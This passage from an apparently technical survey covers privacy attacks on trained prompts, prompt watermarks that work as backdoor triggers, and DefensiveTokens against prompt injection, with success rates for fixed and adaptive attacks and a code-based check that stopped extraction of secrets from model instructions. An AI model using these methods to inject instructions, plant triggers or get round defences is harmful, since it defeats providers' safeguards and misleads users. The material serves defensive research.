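Wu and colleagues also tried to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set. If the photographs show patients with a certain disease, being in the set is itself private information. On a dataset of Asian faces, their best attack was right for 93.2% of photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack relies on the model being more confident about images the prompt was trained on, so it works best against prompts trained for too long on too few images. The prompts in this test were trained for 1,000 passes through 2,000 photographs, as many passes as Bahng and colleagues used.

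Adding a little random noise to the finished prompt protected individual photographs with a tolerable loss of accuracy. Properties of the whole dataset were much harder to hide. Heavier noise reduced accuracy on an eight-class CelebA task from 33.95% to 10.55%, which is worse than guessing, yet an attacker who added the same noise to the practice prompts could still infer the size of the training set almost perfectly. This makes sense because a property of the whole dataset influences the entire prompt, while a single photograph affects it only slightly.

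### Stolen prompts and watermarks

A good prompt takes data and effort to make but is easy to copy, so its owner may want to prove theft. In *PromptCARE*, Yao, Lou and colleagues (2023) consider a developer who licenses prompts to companies that run language models. If one company uses a prompt without paying, the developer can't see the company's files and can only query its service.

To detect copying, a developer can train a watermark into a prompt along with the ordinary task. When a query contains a secret key, the model is more likely to use certain "signal" words in its answer. Otherwise, it answers normally. The developer sends queries with the key to the suspected service and checks for the signal words. If an unrelated prompt would produce a signal word 5% of the time, the chance of it doing so on five independent queries in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

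A thief may filter unusual words out of queries, so the developer can replace the key with a synonym placed in the middle of a sentence. A thief may also try to erase the watermark by swapping words in a hard prompt for synonyms or by training a soft prompt further. Yao and colleagues report that their watermark was robust on six datasets with three language models. *Are You Copying My Prompt?* (2024) presents a similar watermark for visual prompts.

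Technically, this watermark is a backdoor. The secret key is the trigger, and the prompt is trained, as in Du and colleagues' attack, to produce normal answers without the trigger and special ones with it. Only the owner's purpose makes it harmless. A detector of hidden triggers might therefore flag honest sellers' watermarked prompts, and a dishonest seller could describe a backdoor as a watermark. To tell the two apart, buyers would need to know the special answers, which sellers have good reason to keep secret.

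### How DefensiveTokens resist prompt injection

Chen, Wang and colleagues turned the soft prompt into a defence. Their DefensiveTokens are five learned embeddings that go before everything else in the input and make a language model ignore instructions hidden in data. The method has four steps:

1. The provider takes about 51,000 ordinary instructions, some of which come with data, and records how the unprotected model answers them. These answers become the training targets, which helps to preserve the model's usual style.
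2. The provider leaves half of the examples alone and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data of the other half. The target remains the answer to the user's own instruction.
3. Starting from random values, the provider trains the five embeddings on these examples by prompt tuning.
4. The provider publishes the embeddings with the model. A developer adds them when an application reads untrusted text and omits them when it doesn't.

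Training the embeddings took an hour on four processors. They have to work with any instruction, whereas prompt tuning usually teaches a single task. StruQ, the defence that separates instructions from data, uses the same kind of training examples but changes the model's weights.

The next table shows the percentage of injections that succeeded, averaged over four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The "written reminder" repeats the user's task after the data.

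| Test | No defence | Written reminder | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 74.6 | 68.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| SEP | 79.6 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| TaskTracker | 27.0 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| InjecAgent, tool use | 26.6 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised attack | 95.2 | 99.8 | 48.8 | 28.8 |

Five embeddings defend against fixed attacks far better than written instructions do, and nearly as well as retraining the model. In the last row, the attacker knows the DefensiveTokens and uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that defeats them, much as AutoPrompt searches for a helpful one. About half of these attacks succeed, with success rates ranging from 24.6% on Llama 3.1 to 73.6% on Qwen 2.5.

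DefensiveTokens reduced answer quality only slightly. A judge model compared the four models' answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and the four models won 29.7% of the time with DefensiveTokens and 29.8% without. On the SEP questions, against a weaker model, the win rate fell from 52.3% to 51.1%. Chen and colleagues caution that they don't know how much the tokens reduce quality on other kinds of task, which is one reason to let developers leave the tokens out. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) has since adopted the method for a Llama 3.1 model, with 20 tokens instead of five.

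The defence assumes an honest user and malicious data. It does nothing against a user who tries to get around the provider's own rules.

### Prompts for robustness, fairness and privacy

*Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tried a similar defence for image models, training visual prompts to protect a frozen classifier against adversarial examples. A single pattern was not effective, because it stays the same while the attacker designs a separate change for each image. Training a different pattern for each class roughly doubled both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. But the class of a new image is unknown, so the classifier has to try the patterns for all the classes, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

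*Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) adds a learned program, either a pattern or a few tokens, to a frozen model's input to make its decisions depend less on a person's group, such as their sex. During training, a second network predicts the group from the model's output, and the program is trained to make those predictions less accurate while keeping the model's decisions accurate. The researchers argue that the program supplies false cues about the group, which outweigh the real ones. The method requires training examples labelled by group. The bias also remains in the model's weights, so removing the program restores it.

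To protect privacy, *Exploring the Benefits of Visual Prompting in Differential Privacy* (2023) combines visual prompts with training methods that limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. This limit addresses the attack on individual photographs. It does not guarantee that the proportion of men in a dataset stays hidden, because one person's data hardly changes that proportion.

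### Whether the first position favours the defender

One might argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because the provider controls the start of the input. In the language models that Chen and colleagues tested, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. An attacker's text therefore cannot change what the model computes at the DefensiveTokens, while the DefensiveTokens can influence everything the model computes from the attacker's text. The provider can also use any embedding, whereas an attacker who writes a web page is limited to real tokens. (Attackers who can send raw embeddings to an open model escape that limit, and researchers have shown that such access can defeat the model's safety training.)

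Chen and colleagues tested learned tokens at the start and end of the input on Llama 3.1. Without a defence, 69.23% of the fixed attacks succeeded and the model's win rate was 29.07%. Adding five tokens at the start reduced the attack success rate to 0.48% and left the win rate at 28.53%. Adding them at the end instead reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the win rate fell to 5.08%. Placing the tokens at the start therefore preserved quality much better, but the experiment doesn't show that it is safer. A model that answers badly will also follow few injected instructions, so the zero success rate may reflect poor answers rather than a better defence.

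The attacker also has the advantage of acting after seeing the defence. The DefensiveTokens are the same for every input, and the attacker can try one text after another until one works. The optimised attack did this, and its success rate rose from under 2% to almost half. StruQ held up better against the same attack without any special tokens at the start, so controlling the weights seems to help the defender more than controlling the first position.

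That attack requires the model's weights and the defensive embeddings, and a provider that hosts its own model can keep both secret. But attackers can also adapt using only queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences made of written prompts, one of them the reminder in the table above. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an attack that searched for weaknesses succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People also found 178 successful attacks on the reminder by hand. Both defences are weaker than DefensiveTokens, so these figures do not apply to it.

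Current models are harder to attack successfully, but they are not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a standard attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6 protected by its provider's additional defences. An adaptive attack succeeded in 6 with at most 25 queries to the model, and an attacker with more queries would probably succeed in more.

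A provider can respond to a successful attack by training new DefensiveTokens, which is quick and doesn't change the model, but the attacker can then study the new tokens. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to avoid this cycle for at least some harms. It tested nine defences against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from the model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked throughout was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This code worked because the attacker's text can change the model's behaviour but not the code's. However, this kind of check can only detect specific content, such as a password, and would miss a summary that an injected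 instruction had made misleading.
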